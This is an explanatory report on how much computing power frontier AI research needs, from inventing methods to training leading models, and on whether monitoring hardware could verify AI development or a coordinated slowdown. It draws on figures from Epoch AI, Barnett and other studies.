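# Does frontier AI research need large compute, and can hardware use reveal serious AGI work?

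## What is frontier AI research, and how is its computing measured?

Frontier AI research aims to make AI models more capable than the best existing ones. Models at or near the level of the best are called frontier models. Nearly all of them are neural networks, which are programs containing a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers set the parameters in a training run, which passes data through the network on specialised chips. Running the finished model, for example to answer a question or write code, is called inference. Training and inference both require compute, a term used loosely for the computing work done and for the capacity to do it.

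*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) names three technical inputs to AI: data, algorithms and compute. Anyone can copy data and algorithms, but compute comes from physical chips that only a few firms make. These chips sit in large buildings and draw a lot of power, so outsiders have some chance of finding and counting them. Governments that want to monitor AI development therefore tend to start with hardware. But monitoring hardware may miss some important advances. According to the same paper, the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, came from researchers who had roughly the same data and compute as others.

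This became a practical problem in 2026. On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" just as the companies may be close to automating AI research. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a slowdown, though they did not call for one now. They numbered 1,171 in one early copy and 1,324 by 2 August according to Willison (2026). Experts told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that no company can credibly slow down alone. The laboratories therefore want rules under which a neutral party can verify that everyone has slowed, and hardware is an obvious thing for that party to check.

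### Four activities under one name

People use "AI research" to mean at least four activities: inventing a method, showing that it works at scale, training a leading model and running that model. The amount of computing they require varies by a factor of more than ten million.

Inventing a method usually means training small models with and without the new idea and comparing them. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, added up the computation for every model that the Transformer's inventors trained for their 2017 paper, including variants built only to see which parts mattered. The inventors trained all of these models on one machine with eight chips. Other inventions need many chips but very little computation. For example, the test runs for ZeRO, a technique for spreading the memory load of training across chips, were so short that Barnett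 counts their computation as negligible. The runs still needed hardware equal to about 50 of Nvidia's H100 chips, because ZeRO coordinates many chips and has to be tested on them.

The next step is to test the method at scale, since an idea that helps a small model may not help a large one. Developers repeat the comparison on bigger models before they use the method in an expensive training run. These tests can take far more compute than inventing the method did. Barnett warns that his figures mostly leave out this compute, because only some of the papers he examined include large tests and the follow-up work is often spread across several later papers.

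Training a leading model is a single enormous job that occupies linked chips for months. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry's hardware, estimates that the compute used for this training has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Published figures for "training compute" generally leave out earlier trial runs, which can make them misleading. Epoch AI thinks the final training run of OpenAI's GPT-5 used less compute than that of the earlier GPT-4.5, but that GPT-5's development as a whole probably used more, because spending on research and experiments had risen so much.

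Running a model, known as inference, consists of many small jobs. Each needs little hardware compared with a training run, but the total is large because there are so many users. OpenAI serves around a billion people, and in 2025 it divided its compute roughly evenly between inference and research and development, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Data centres would still be busy if companies stopped building more powerful models tomorrow because, as 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) points out, people could go on using ChatGPT exactly as before.

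Sastry and colleagues divide the process a little differently, into design, training, enhancement and deployment. Their scheme covers a single model, but much of the inventing and proving happens before work on that model begins, using models that are never released. Separating inventing and proving from the other stages helps in working out what an outsider can detect.

### Work, speed and power

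A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The total number of FLOP in a training run measures how much computation was done, while FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures how fast hardware can work. Writers often confuse the two, but a machine with low FLOP/s can do as many FLOP in a year as a faster one does in a week.

Analysts usually measure computing speed against the H100 chip. Barnett estimates its speed at about 1,000 trillion operations per second, or 10^15 FLOP/s, and treats 5 H100s as equal to 16 of the older A100s. An H100-equivalent is the number of other chips that matches one H100, which lets analysts compare sites with different hardware.

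No real training run reaches a chip's full speed, because chips spend time waiting for memory and for each other. The fraction they do reach is the utilisation. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its database of AI models, puts it at 30–50% for large runs spread over many chips. The same document gives two ways to estimate the total work in a run:

- Count the operations. Passing one token (a word or part of one) through an ordinary language model takes about two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much again. So training costs roughly 6 × parameters × tokens.
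- Start from the hardware. Multiply the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their speed and their utilisation.

Under the same counting rule, generating text (inference) takes about two operations per parameter for each token, compared with six in training, because it needs only the first pass. A model therefore has to process about three times as many tokens in use as it did in training before running it has taken more computation than training it.

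Site power is the rate at which a whole data centre uses electricity, including for cooling, and is measured in megawatts (millions of watts). An H100 chip draws at most 700 watts by itself. For Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, Epoch AI multiplied that by 2.03 for the surrounding equipment and by 1.2 for cooling and electrical losses, then took three quarters of the result because chips in training average less than their peak. This gives an average of about 1.3 kilowatts per chip. The peak would be 1.7 kilowatts, and a site needs a supply that can meet its peak. Epoch AI's database uses smaller overheads and no reduction for average use, which gives 1.4 kilowatts per chip.

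### From operations to chips and megawatts

The hardware method, turned round, gives the number of chips that a job needs:

**chips = total FLOP ÷ (FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds)**

Assuming 10^15 FLOP/s per H100 and 40% utilisation, each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. Over ninety days, or about 7.8 million seconds, that comes to about 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP per chip. The number of chips needed to finish a job in ninety days is the job's total FLOP divided by this figure, and the average site power is the number of chips multiplied by 1.3 kilowatts.

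| Job | Total FLOP | Time | H100s | Average site power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All experiments in the 2017 Transformer paper | 4 × 10^19 | 28 hours | 1 | 1.3 kW |
| Training GPT-4 (OpenAI, 2023) | 2 × 10^25 | 90 days | 6,400 | 8 MW |
| Training Grok 4 (xAI, 2025) | 5 × 10^26 | 90 days | 161,000 | 210 MW |

These figures are conversions to one type of chip and do not describe the hardware the developers used. The Transformer team used eight P100s, a much slower chip. At the same 40% utilisation, the eight together would have needed about two weeks to do what one H100 does in just over a day. Most of that computing went into experiments rather than the model that made the paper famous. Epoch AI's layer-by-layer count for a single Transformer is about 7 × 10^18 FLOP, less than a fifth of Barnett's total for the paper.

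The GPT-4 row needs more caution. The 90 days are reasonable, since Lee (2025) gives 90 to 100 in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, but the compute total is less certain. Epoch AI puts models of similar size at 1 to 4 × 10^25 FLOP, but OpenAI has not published the details, and the estimate for GPT-4 rests on secondhand reporting. Epoch AI's database therefore labels the entry "Speculative", which means the true value could be up to 31 times higher or lower. If that margin applied to compute, the 6,400 chips could be anywhere from about 200 to about 200,000. The real range is probably narrower, because the label describes the least certain of three quantities (compute, parameters and dataset size), which may not be compute.

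A second estimate provides a partial check for Grok 4. Epoch AI estimates that the run took 246 million H100-hours and 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity. Over 90 days, that equals about 114,000 H100s running continuously, well short of 161,000. The gap comes from utilisation. To do 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 246 million chip-hours, each chip would have to sustain about 56% of its nominal speed, above Epoch AI's own typical range. Either xAI achieved unusually high utilisation or one of the two estimates is off, and it is hard to say which because both rely on vague public statements from the company. This kind of conversion can distinguish a site with 6,000 chips from one with 100,000, but not one with 114,000 from one with 161,000.

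The time in the formula is also a choice. Developers of leading models want results within months, and Epoch AI estimates that one large OpenAI run took 90 to 165 days on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s. The same computation can be done faster with more chips or slower with fewer. Training GPT-4 in 30 days would take about 19,000 H100s. Training it over a full year would take about 1,600, with an average draw of around 2 megawatts. So an observer who knows the size of a site can tell how fast its owner can work, but still has to guess how long the owner is willing to wait.

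Newer chips do more work per watt, which further complicates converting megawatts back to chips. OpenAI has disclosed that its compute drew about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI translates these into 103,000 and 1.74 million H100-equivalents, or 1.9 kilowatts per H100-equivalent at the first date and 1.1 at the second. (The chip figures are based on the power figures and Epoch AI's view of which chips OpenAI was using, so they are not an independent check.) The 1.3 kilowatts in the table suits a site full of H100s, but applying it to a site full of newer chips would underestimate the site's computing capacity.

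### What would count as serious AGI work?

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means an AI that matches skilled humans across most intellectual work, though definitions vary. Saying that an organisation is doing "serious AGI work" might mean that it has the capacity to train advanced models, that it is using that capacity, or that it intends to build AGI. These claims need different evidence, but people easily confuse them.

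Capacity is the most physical of these measures, but finding a large data centre and its owner may not reveal whose models run there. The industry had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI guesses that about 16 million of them were running. Its median estimates for five leading developers (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's superintelligence laboratory and SpaceXAI, as xAI is now called) add up to about 6 million, so other organisations were using most of the world's AI chips. Ownership is also a poor guide to who uses a data centre, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the hardware they use, while SpaceX rents out some of its own to Anthropic and Google.

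It is harder to establish what the chips are being used for. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) treats locating AI chips and checking that known chips are not carrying out a large training run as separate problems, with separate tools. The size of a site does not show whether such a run is under way. Lee estimates that by late 2025 Microsoft's data centre in Atlanta could have completed 23 runs the size of GPT-4's every month, so a single such run would occupy only a small part of it and the rest could be doing anything. Training runs are also not the only activity of interest. The international agreement that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose to prevent premature superintelligence would restrict dangerous research as well as the scale of training. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that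 companies log every chip-hour under headings such as research and development, inference for customers, inference for the company's own use, and monitoring. Only the company can fill in that log, so the proposal also needs auditors.

A recent case shows how little the public can currently see of AI companies' activity. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining a new model by at least six weeks, as The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reported. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training. The newsletter essay *Same Song, New Ticker* objected that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original date or would see the run begin. The essay concedes that Anthropic had disclosed a delay in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk, and that is decent evidence that something was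 delayed. But this evidence comes from a legal document rather than from observing the training itself. Anthropic's chips were not necessarily idle during the delay, since the company could have used them for experiments or customers.

Intent can't be measured in FLOP, chips or megawatts. A company could train the same network on the same chips to build AGI or to make a better product to sell, and all three figures would be identical. An organisation can also be sincere about building AGI while it is still testing ideas on eight chips. To learn what a developer is aiming at, an outsider has to establish which definition of AGI its people have in mind, then look at what they say, write and plan.

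## How did deep learning come to need so much hardware?

Deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, needed little hardware when it took off in the early 2010s. Some of its best-known early results came from one or two graphics processors (GPUs), chips that were designed for video games but are also good at the multiplications inside a neural network. Leading training runs now use tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Money explains part of the growth, but researchers also had to learn how to make many chips work on one network and that larger networks improved results enough to justify the effort.

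### Cats, faces and gaming cards

In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (2011), Le, Ranzato and colleagues at Google and Stanford trained one of the first very large networks, with a billion parameters, on still frames from 10 million YouTube videos. They wanted to know whether it would learn to recognise objects from unlabelled images, and to some extent it did. The best single unit in the network could tell faces from other images with 81.7% accuracy, compared with 64.8% for always answering "no face". The network became famous because it also learned to respond to cats.

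Training took three days on 1,000 machines with 16,000 processor cores (the calculating units inside ordinary processors). One copy of the network filled 169 machines. The team ran five copies, each on a fifth of the data, while central servers collected the adjustments from every copy and sent back updated parameters.

Andrew Ng, who worked on that project, was also part of a Stanford group that soon trained a similar network on much cheaper hardware. *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* (Coates, Huval and colleagues, 2013) reports that training took a couple of days on three machines, each holding four Nvidia gaming cards. The group's best face detector reached 88% on a closely matched test. The Register (2013), citing Wired, put the cost of Google's equipment at about $1 million and that of the Stanford system at about $20,000.

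The group connected those three machines with InfiniBand, a kind of network common in supercomputers and much faster than a standard office network. A gaming card could compute the adjustments for an image in milliseconds, but copying them to another machine over an office network would have taken at least 8 seconds, so the cards would have been idle nearly all the time. The group also wrote software that gave each card its own part of every image. Large training runs still depend on fast links, which is one reason developers put so many chips in the same building.

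The Stanford group then used 16 machines to train a network with 11 billion parameters, about six times as many. It did slightly worse. Its best unit for faces scored 86.5%, compared with 88.2% for the smaller network, and its best unit for cats scored 69.4%, compared with 73.0%. In 2013, a university group could already build more hardware than it knew how to use, and Coates and colleagues suggested that networks of this size might need new algorithms.

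The result that persuaded most of the field came from an even smaller machine. AlexNet, a University of Toronto network, won the 2012 ImageNet competition, in which programs had to name the objects in photographs. Its five guesses included the right object about 85% of the time, against 74% for the runner-up. Unlike Google's network, it learned from labelled images. Training took five to six days on two gaming GPUs. OpenAI's 2018 analysis "AI and Compute" estimates the total at about 5 × 10^17 FLOP, which one H100 running at 40% utilisation would complete in about 20 minutes.

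### Learning to use many chips at once

For a couple of years after AlexNet, most researchers used one to eight GPUs because few had the software to use more. According to OpenAI, large projects used 10 to 100 GPUs from 2014 to 2016 and then reached a limit. Researchers usually spread the work across chips by giving each one different training examples and combining the resulting adjustments to the model. Beyond a certain point, extra examples in each step improved the adjustment very little, so extra chips were mostly wasted.

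Researchers got past this limit around 2016 and 2017 by learning to train with much larger batches of examples and by getting faster links and specialised chips such as Google's TPU. They also took up problems that split easily into separate jobs, such as neural architecture search, in which a program tries out thousands of network designs. One such project trained 12,800 small networks on 800 GPUs over 28 days.

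The Transformer, trained on eight GPUs, also appeared in 2017. Based on OpenAI's figures, the architecture search took roughly 250 to 350 times as much compute as training the Transformer, though the Transformer proved far more important. Its design did a lot to make later growth possible. Earlier language networks processed a text one word after another, so each step had to wait for the last. A Transformer processes all the words in a passage at once during training, which lets training use many chips at the same time.

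AlphaGo Zero, also from 2017, was the largest known training run of its day. DeepMind trained it to play Go purely through games against itself. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver et al., 2017) describes how the program explored about 1,600 continuations before each move, over millions of games. Most of the compute therefore went into producing games to learn from. OpenAI estimated the total at 300,000 times AlexNet's, or about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP, which about 50 H100s could perform in ninety days.

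Other programs soon reached similar strength with less compute. In an analysis of training efficiency, OpenAI estimated that DeepMind's AlphaZero matched AlphaGo Zero a year later with an eighth of the compute. Facebook released an open version called ELF OpenGo, trained on about 2,000 GPUs. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), by David Wu, described KataGo, an open program that overtook ELF OpenGo after 19 days on fewer than 30 GPUs. Wu estimated that this was about a fiftyfold reduction in compute, which came from many improvements to the method, some of them specific to Go.

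From about 2020, the largest training runs were for language models. OpenAI trained GPT-3 that year on part of a cluster that Microsoft had built for it, using about 3 × 10^23 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate. About 100 H100s could do that much computation in ninety days. GPT-4's 2 × 10^25 FLOP, in 2023, would take about 20,000 A100s, the standard chip of the time, running for ninety days. OpenAI had to spread the training of GPT-4.5, released in 2025, over several clusters, according to its chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, who is quoted in *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on the model.

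Data centres have grown further since. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, lists SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis as the largest known AI data centre, with capacity equal to 1.5 million H100s. If the whole site could work on one job, it could repeat the Grok 4 run in about ten days. Meta's Hyperion site should reach the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028. *Largest AI Data Center* fits a trend to the successive record-holders and finds that the record grows by a factor of 3.3 each year. This rate is rough because the fit uses only ten observations.

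### How fast has training compute grown?

OpenAI's 2018 analysis of training compute was the first to attract wide attention. OpenAI estimated the compute used for well-known results from 2012 onwards, based on either the number of operations or the hardware. The two methods agreed to within 10% for AlexNet, although OpenAI claimed accuracy only to within a factor of two or three. It found that the compute used in the largest runs was doubling every 3.4 months, or growing more than tenfold a year. Carey (2018) pointed out in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that at that pace the cost would soon exceed anyone's budget.

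In 2020, GPT-3 used only about 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had three years earlier, and one analyst concluded that growth had stalled. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) explained both this apparent stall and the rapid growth OpenAI had reported earlier, using a larger dataset of 123 systems going back to 1952. Until about 2010, training compute doubled every 21 months, roughly in step with improvements in chips. After that it doubled about every six months. A separate group of very large models appeared in late 2015, starting with AlphaGo. These models used 10 to 100 times as much compute as others, but their compute grew more slowly. OpenAI had overestimated growth because it drew one line through 15 systems, starting with ordinary models and ending with a very large one. Comparing AlphaGo Zero with GPT-3 underestimates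 growth because both belong to the very large group.

 

Sevilla and colleagues sorted the models into giants and others by intuition, looked for a statistical justification afterwards, and say they are not confident in the split. The slower growth rate is based on only 16 models. In 2024, Epoch AI revisited the question with three times as many estimates and a simpler definition of a frontier model as one of the ten largest at its release. It left out two AlphaGo programs as untypical and found that growth in frontier training compute had slowed to about 4.2 times a year after 2018. One possible reason, which Epoch AI isn't confident in, is that early researchers were using only a little of the existing hardware, so they could scale up quickly until training runs reached about 10^22 FLOP and needed large dedicated clusters.

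| Analysis | What it measured | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018 | 15 well-known large results | 2012–2018 | 3.4 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues, 2022 | 72 regular-scale models | 2010–2022 | 5.7 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues, 2022 | 16 large-scale models | 2015–2022 | 9.9 months |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Notable models of all sizes | 2010–2024 | 5.9 months |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Frontier language models | since 2020 | 5.2 months |

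The last row is the fivefold yearly growth that people usually quote today. Using an earlier version of this trend, Epoch AI started from GPT-3 and assumed that compute grew by a factor of four or five each year. This gave 1 to 3 × 10^25 FLOP for the largest model of March 2023. Epoch AI's separate estimate for GPT-4 falls inside that range, which is reasonable evidence for the earlier trend.

More chips account for the largest share of the growth in training compute. Epoch AI found that each year since 2018, developers used 1.69 times as many chips as the year before, ran them 1.53 times as long and had chips 1.41 times as fast. Faster chips explain only about a quarter of the growth. Longer runs explain about a third, but runs can't keep getting longer indefinitely, because a developer who trains for too long ends up with a model based on old methods and old chips. Epoch AI thinks growth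 could slow after 2027 for this reason, unless developers add chips faster.

Recent data points are also less reliable than older ones, because companies now publish less. When Epoch AI has no details of a language model's training, it often infers the compute from the model's test scores. On models whose compute is known, this method is off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and for one Chinese model it gave more than four times the true figure. These estimates can help fill in a trend, but they can't show that compute causes good performance, because they rely on that assumption.

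### Where the trend broke

GPT-5 was the clearest break from the trend of rising training compute. Earlier GPT models had each used about 100 times as much compute as the one before. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the publication Transformer, estimates that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP to continue that pattern. OpenAI probably trained it with less compute than GPT-4.5.

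GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because post-training had become a better use of compute. Until 2024, developers typically spent 100 times as much on pretraining as on post-training, the later stage that teaches a model to do particular kinds of task well. Then they found ways to make models reason through problems at length. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) roughly estimates that these methods let a model do as well with a tenth of the pretraining. In its illustration, $20 million of pretraining plus $2 million of the new post-training matches $200 million of pretraining plus $2 million of the old post-training. OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but competitors were ahead in coding, and it did not have time to run the additional experiments and prepare the additional training problems this would have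 required.

Epoch AI expected the break to be temporary and predicted that GPT-6 would use more compute than GPT-4.5. It reasoned that post-training compute was growing so quickly that it would soon match pretraining compute, after which further increases would be expensive again. Public data don't show whether growth has resumed. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, from mid-2025, as the largest known training run, at 5 × 10^26 FLOP. At fivefold yearly growth, the largest run would have reached about 3 × 10^27 FLOP by then. Either the largest runs have grown more slowly than that, or companies have done larger ones and not disclosed enough to estimate their compute.

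### Why scale paid off

Companies would not have paid for this growth without some confidence in the return. A scaling law gave them that confidence. It is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that relates a model's error to its size, data or compute. Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured the loss, which is lower the better a model predicts the next token of a text. When they chose the best model size for each amount of compute, they found approximately:

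**loss ∝ compute^(−0.05)**

Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, so the loss falls by 11%. Halving it would take about a million times the compute. These are poor returns by most standards, but they were steady over many orders of magnitude, so a developer could train a few small models and estimate how well a large one would perform before buying the hardware. Under this formula, compute had to grow by multiplication because each further 11% reduction requires ten times as much compute as the last.

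A scaling law describes a particular way of training, and a better way can change it. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022) showed that developers had been building models too large for the amount of text they trained on. Its 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, outperformed a 280-billion-parameter model trained with the same compute. The formula also predicts loss rather than usefulness, and it does not give the loss at which a model learns to write working code. Even so, Epoch AI attributes about two thirds of the improvement in language models over the decade to 2024 to scale, and the rest to better methods.

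Richard Sutton, a pioneer of learning by trial and error, argued in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" that researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and vision kept trying to build human knowledge into their programs. This helped at first, but general methods that could use more computation eventually did much better. Sutton expected this to continue because computation keeps getting cheaper.

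The main objection, which the roboticist Rodney Brooks made in his reply, "A Better Lesson" (2019), is that people still build in knowledge, but in different places. Image networks such as AlexNet work well partly because a person designed them to treat an object the same way wherever it appears in a picture. People also choose and label the training data. The Stanford network with 11 billion parameters supports Brooks, since having much more capacity than its predecessor brought no improvement. KataGo also supports him, because its reduction in compute came partly from building in facts about Go. But none of this contradicts Sutton's claim about which methods win in the long run. The Transformer is a human design, and it lasted because it kept improving with more compute.

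Sutton's reason for expecting the pattern to continue, that computation keeps getting cheaper, is weaker. Cheaper computation accounts for only a small part of the growth in training compute since 2012, which has come mainly from developers spending more. Epoch AI finds that a dollar spent on AI chips buys about 1.5 times as much performance each year, while training compute grows fivefold, so the cost of training has risen about 3.5 times a year.

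### The claim that ordinary processors would do

Some researchers thought the field was buying the wrong hardware. In *SLIDE: In Defense of Smart Algorithms over Hardware Acceleration for Large-Scale Deep Learning Systems*, Chen and colleagues (2019) trained a network in one hour on an ordinary 44-core processor, compared with 3.5 hours using Google's standard TensorFlow software on an Nvidia V100, then a leading AI chip. For each example, SLIDE used a fast lookup method to guess which units in the network would matter and calculated only those. GPUs are fastest at large, regular blocks of multiplication, so they gain much less from skipping scattered pieces.

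The result was real but narrow, because the test network had to choose among hundreds of thousands of products. Nearly all of its computation was in a huge final layer, where almost every unit was irrelevant to a given example. Most of a transformer's computation is dense multiplication, which suits GPUs. The group published a faster version in 2021, and some of its members started a company to sell training on ordinary processors, but developers of leading models kept buying GPUs and TPUs. Many of these developers also use only part of a network at a time, through a method called mixture of experts, which began separately, before SLIDE. It activates whole blocks of units, which GPUs handle well.

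### Old results get cheap while the frontier moves

The number of machines needed for Google's image network fell from 1,000 to three in about two years. OpenAI reports that the Transformer beat a leading translation system from three years earlier with 61 times less training compute. Go programs also came to need less computing, and in each case most of the reduction came from better methods or better-suited chips.

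OpenAI found that the compute needed to reach a fixed standard in image recognition halved about every 17 months, which is a factor of about 4 over three years. Chips that improve by half each year in performance per dollar give another factor of 3.3. Together they make an old result about 14 times cheaper to reproduce after three years, while fivefold yearly growth makes the largest training runs 125 times bigger. The rates come from different periods and kinds of model, so the exact numbers mean little, but the difference between them is large. A small group can afford to repeat more and more of what the leading developers did a few years ago, even as its own training runs fall further behind theirs in size.

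## How much computing does it take to invent a new method?

Inventors of new AI methods have often needed very little computing, at least for the experiments they published. The best evidence comes from Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who presented his study at a workshop in July 2025. He started from Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's DeepSeek-V3, because both were among the best open models when they came out and their developers described the training in detail. He found 36 pretraining methods behind these two models and three of their predecessors. He counted a method only if the developers had used it or named it as the inspiration for something they used.

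Barnett used the paper that introduced each method to estimate the total computation and hardware capacity involved. He estimated total computation by adding up the FLOP used to train every model the inventors trained, and hardware capacity by multiplying the number of chips they used by the speed of each. Some inventors gave him figures privately. He left an estimate blank when a paper gave too little detail.

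| Method | What it does | Total FLOP | Time on one H100 | Hardware, in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding (2015) | Splits text into tokens | 9 × 10^18 | 6 hours | 0.02 |
| Transformer (2017) | Basic design of language models | 4 × 10^19 | 28 hours | 0.08 |
| RMSNorm (2019) | Keeps numbers inside the network in a steady range | 1.4 × 10^20 | 4 days | 0.15 |
| ZeRO (2019) | Spreads the memory load across chips | Negligible | – | 50 |
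| FlashAttention (2022) | Speeds up a central step of the Transformer | 6.2 × 10^20 | 18 days | 2.5 |
| Multi-token prediction (2024) | Trains a model to predict several tokens at once | 3.9 × 10^23 | 30 years | Not known |

The times assume 40% utilisation. Multi-token prediction is the most expensive entry in the catalogue, at nearly 10,000 times the Transformer's total.

Nine of the 36 methods used a negligible number of FLOP. Most of these nine divide a calculation among chips or reorder it without changing the result, so their inventors don't need to train a model to the end to check its quality. They only need to show that training runs faster or fits into less memory, which takes a few training steps. Those steps can still require a lot of hardware, as with ZeRO. The inventors of PTD-P, a 2021 scheme for splitting a model in several ways at once, used hardware equal to about 480 H100s,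 the most in the catalogue, but did almost no computation on it.

### What a cap on computing would have stopped

Barnett examined whether governments could slow the invention of new methods by limiting researchers' compute. He considered a cap on the operations a researcher may perform in a given period and a cap on the hardware a researcher may own or use, and counted the methods whose original experiments would have been possible under each. About half would have been possible with no more operations than it took to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and about half with no more hardware than eight H100s. He concluded that caps alone are unlikely to slow progress in methods dramatically, and that US limits on chip exports are unlikely to do so in rival countries either.

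The two halves contain different methods. The nine methods that used negligible FLOP would pass any cap on total computation, but at least five of them needed more hardware than eight H100s. A government that imposed both caps would therefore have blocked more methods than either result alone suggests.

The hardware result also rests on less evidence. Barnett's list gives a hardware figure for only 23 methods, of which 14 fit within eight H100s. The 13 methods without a hardware figure include all eight from 2024, and seven of those eight each used more than 6 × 10^22 FLOP, at least 1,500 times the Transformer's total. Eight H100s would take about seven months to do that much computation. Researchers could still have invented these methods under a hardware cap, but they would have waited a long time for each result. Barnett thinks his count overstates the effect of caps, because researchers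 could run their chips for longer or use them more carefully.

The compute used to invent a new method is also rising. Excluding methods with negligible totals, the FLOP used grew by a factor of 2.53 a year (95% confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38), and hardware capacity grew by a factor of 2.14 (1.44 to 2.76). Computing power per dollar improved by a factor of only about 1.3 a year, by the estimate Barnett uses, so inventors were also spending more. The compute for leading training runs has grown faster, about fivefold a year. If both trends hold, the compute used to develop a typical new method will shrink by about half each year relative to a leading run.

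Barnett extends his trends to 2028 and gets a median of about 1,000 H100s and 10^24 FLOP per method. A thousand H100s could do that much computation in about a month, while eight would need ten years. He therefore thinks caps near these levels might begin to slow invention. He estimates that these levels are 10 to 100 times lower than what developers used to train leading models in 2025, though Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 is 500 times higher than 10^24. The projection is rough because it relies on a few dozen papers and the hardware trend has no data from 2024.

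### Cheap papers and cheap research

Half of these methods took little compute, but this doesn't show that research in general does, because authors choose which experiments to report and Barnett's totals leave out the failures. He suggested interviewing researchers to find out how much this matters. Some papers from 2026 now report their own compute use in GPU-hours (one chip running for one hour).

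*DeepLoop* (2026), on language models that pass text through the same layers several times, reports about 3,700 GPU-hours for the main experiments and about 7,000 more for variants and tests left out of the paper. *LeAct* (2026), on teaching models to reason about poker and other games, reports 1,500 GPU-hours for the published experiments and 5,000 for the whole project. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), on building reasoning models in Cantonese, reports 1,697 GPU-hours for the main stage, or 2,472 with failed attempts included. Across the three papers, counting the additional work makes the GPU-hours 1.5 to 3.3 times as high. Three papers are a small sample, and authors who publish such figures may be unusual in other ways.

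A factor of three wouldn't change Barnett's conclusion much, since the Transformer's experiments would still fit into three and a half days on one H100. The larger omission is that Barnett's catalogue contains only successes. It leaves out projects that never led to a paper and papers whose ideas no leading developer adopted. If researchers have to try twenty ideas to find one that ends up in a leading model, a useful idea takes twenty times as much compute as an average attempt. Nobody outside the large companies knows the real ratio.

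Barnett leaves out most of the later tests in large models and all of the earlier work that each method builds on. The earlier work matters less to what a small group could discover now, since the next inventor doesn't have to repeat it once it is in the public literature.

Methods that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have kept secret are also missing. These companies work at the largest scale, so their inventions may well have taken more compute, but there is no way to check. Other problems with the data could make the estimates too high or too low. Companies may avoid publishing details of their hardware, and developers tend to cite their own colleagues. For example, DeepSeek's staff invented 5 of the 17 methods that Barnett lists for DeepSeek-V3.

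However, most of these inventors worked at companies with plenty of chips and had little reason to economise. With less compute, they would probably have run smaller experiments, stopped the unpromising ones sooner and looked for different kinds of method. They may therefore have needed less compute than Barnett's figures, which are a minimum only for what they used. His catalogue is good evidence that a few chips can be enough to demonstrate a particular method, but much weaker evidence about how much compute a research programme needs to keep producing such methods.

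### Were the cheap methods the ones that mattered?

Barnett counts every method equally, but some improved models far more than others. Researchers often measure a method's value by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to rise to give the same improvement without it. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) describes tests that a University of Chicago group ran on a small version of GPT-2 with 165 million parameters. Three widely used methods, FlashAttention, RoPE (a way of encoding word order) and layer normalisation (a relative of RMSNorm), together gave a gain of about 3.5. Josephson cites gains of 10 to 50 for the Transformer in large models.

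Josephson divides methods into those that help at any size and those that help only with a lot of compute, and guesses that the second group accounts for about 99% of the total gain so far. *On the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, from MIT's FutureTech laboratory, extends its results to the largest models of 2025 and reaches a similar figure, 91%, for methods whose benefit depends on scale. Josephson concludes that the most valuable methods took large amounts of compute to develop and validate.

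That conclusion doesn't follow for development. The Transformer is the most valuable method on Josephson's list, yet it needed some of the least compute on Barnett's. Its advantage grew with scale, but its inventors could already see it on eight chips. Josephson's group also tested only one small model, so it had to rely on published work to decide which methods need scale. A commenter on *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* disputed one of these decisions, which classed multi-query attention, a way of saving memory, as having little benefit in small models. The commenter argued that people may not have cared about saving memory at the time, and that anyone could have predicted the benefit for large models from first principles.

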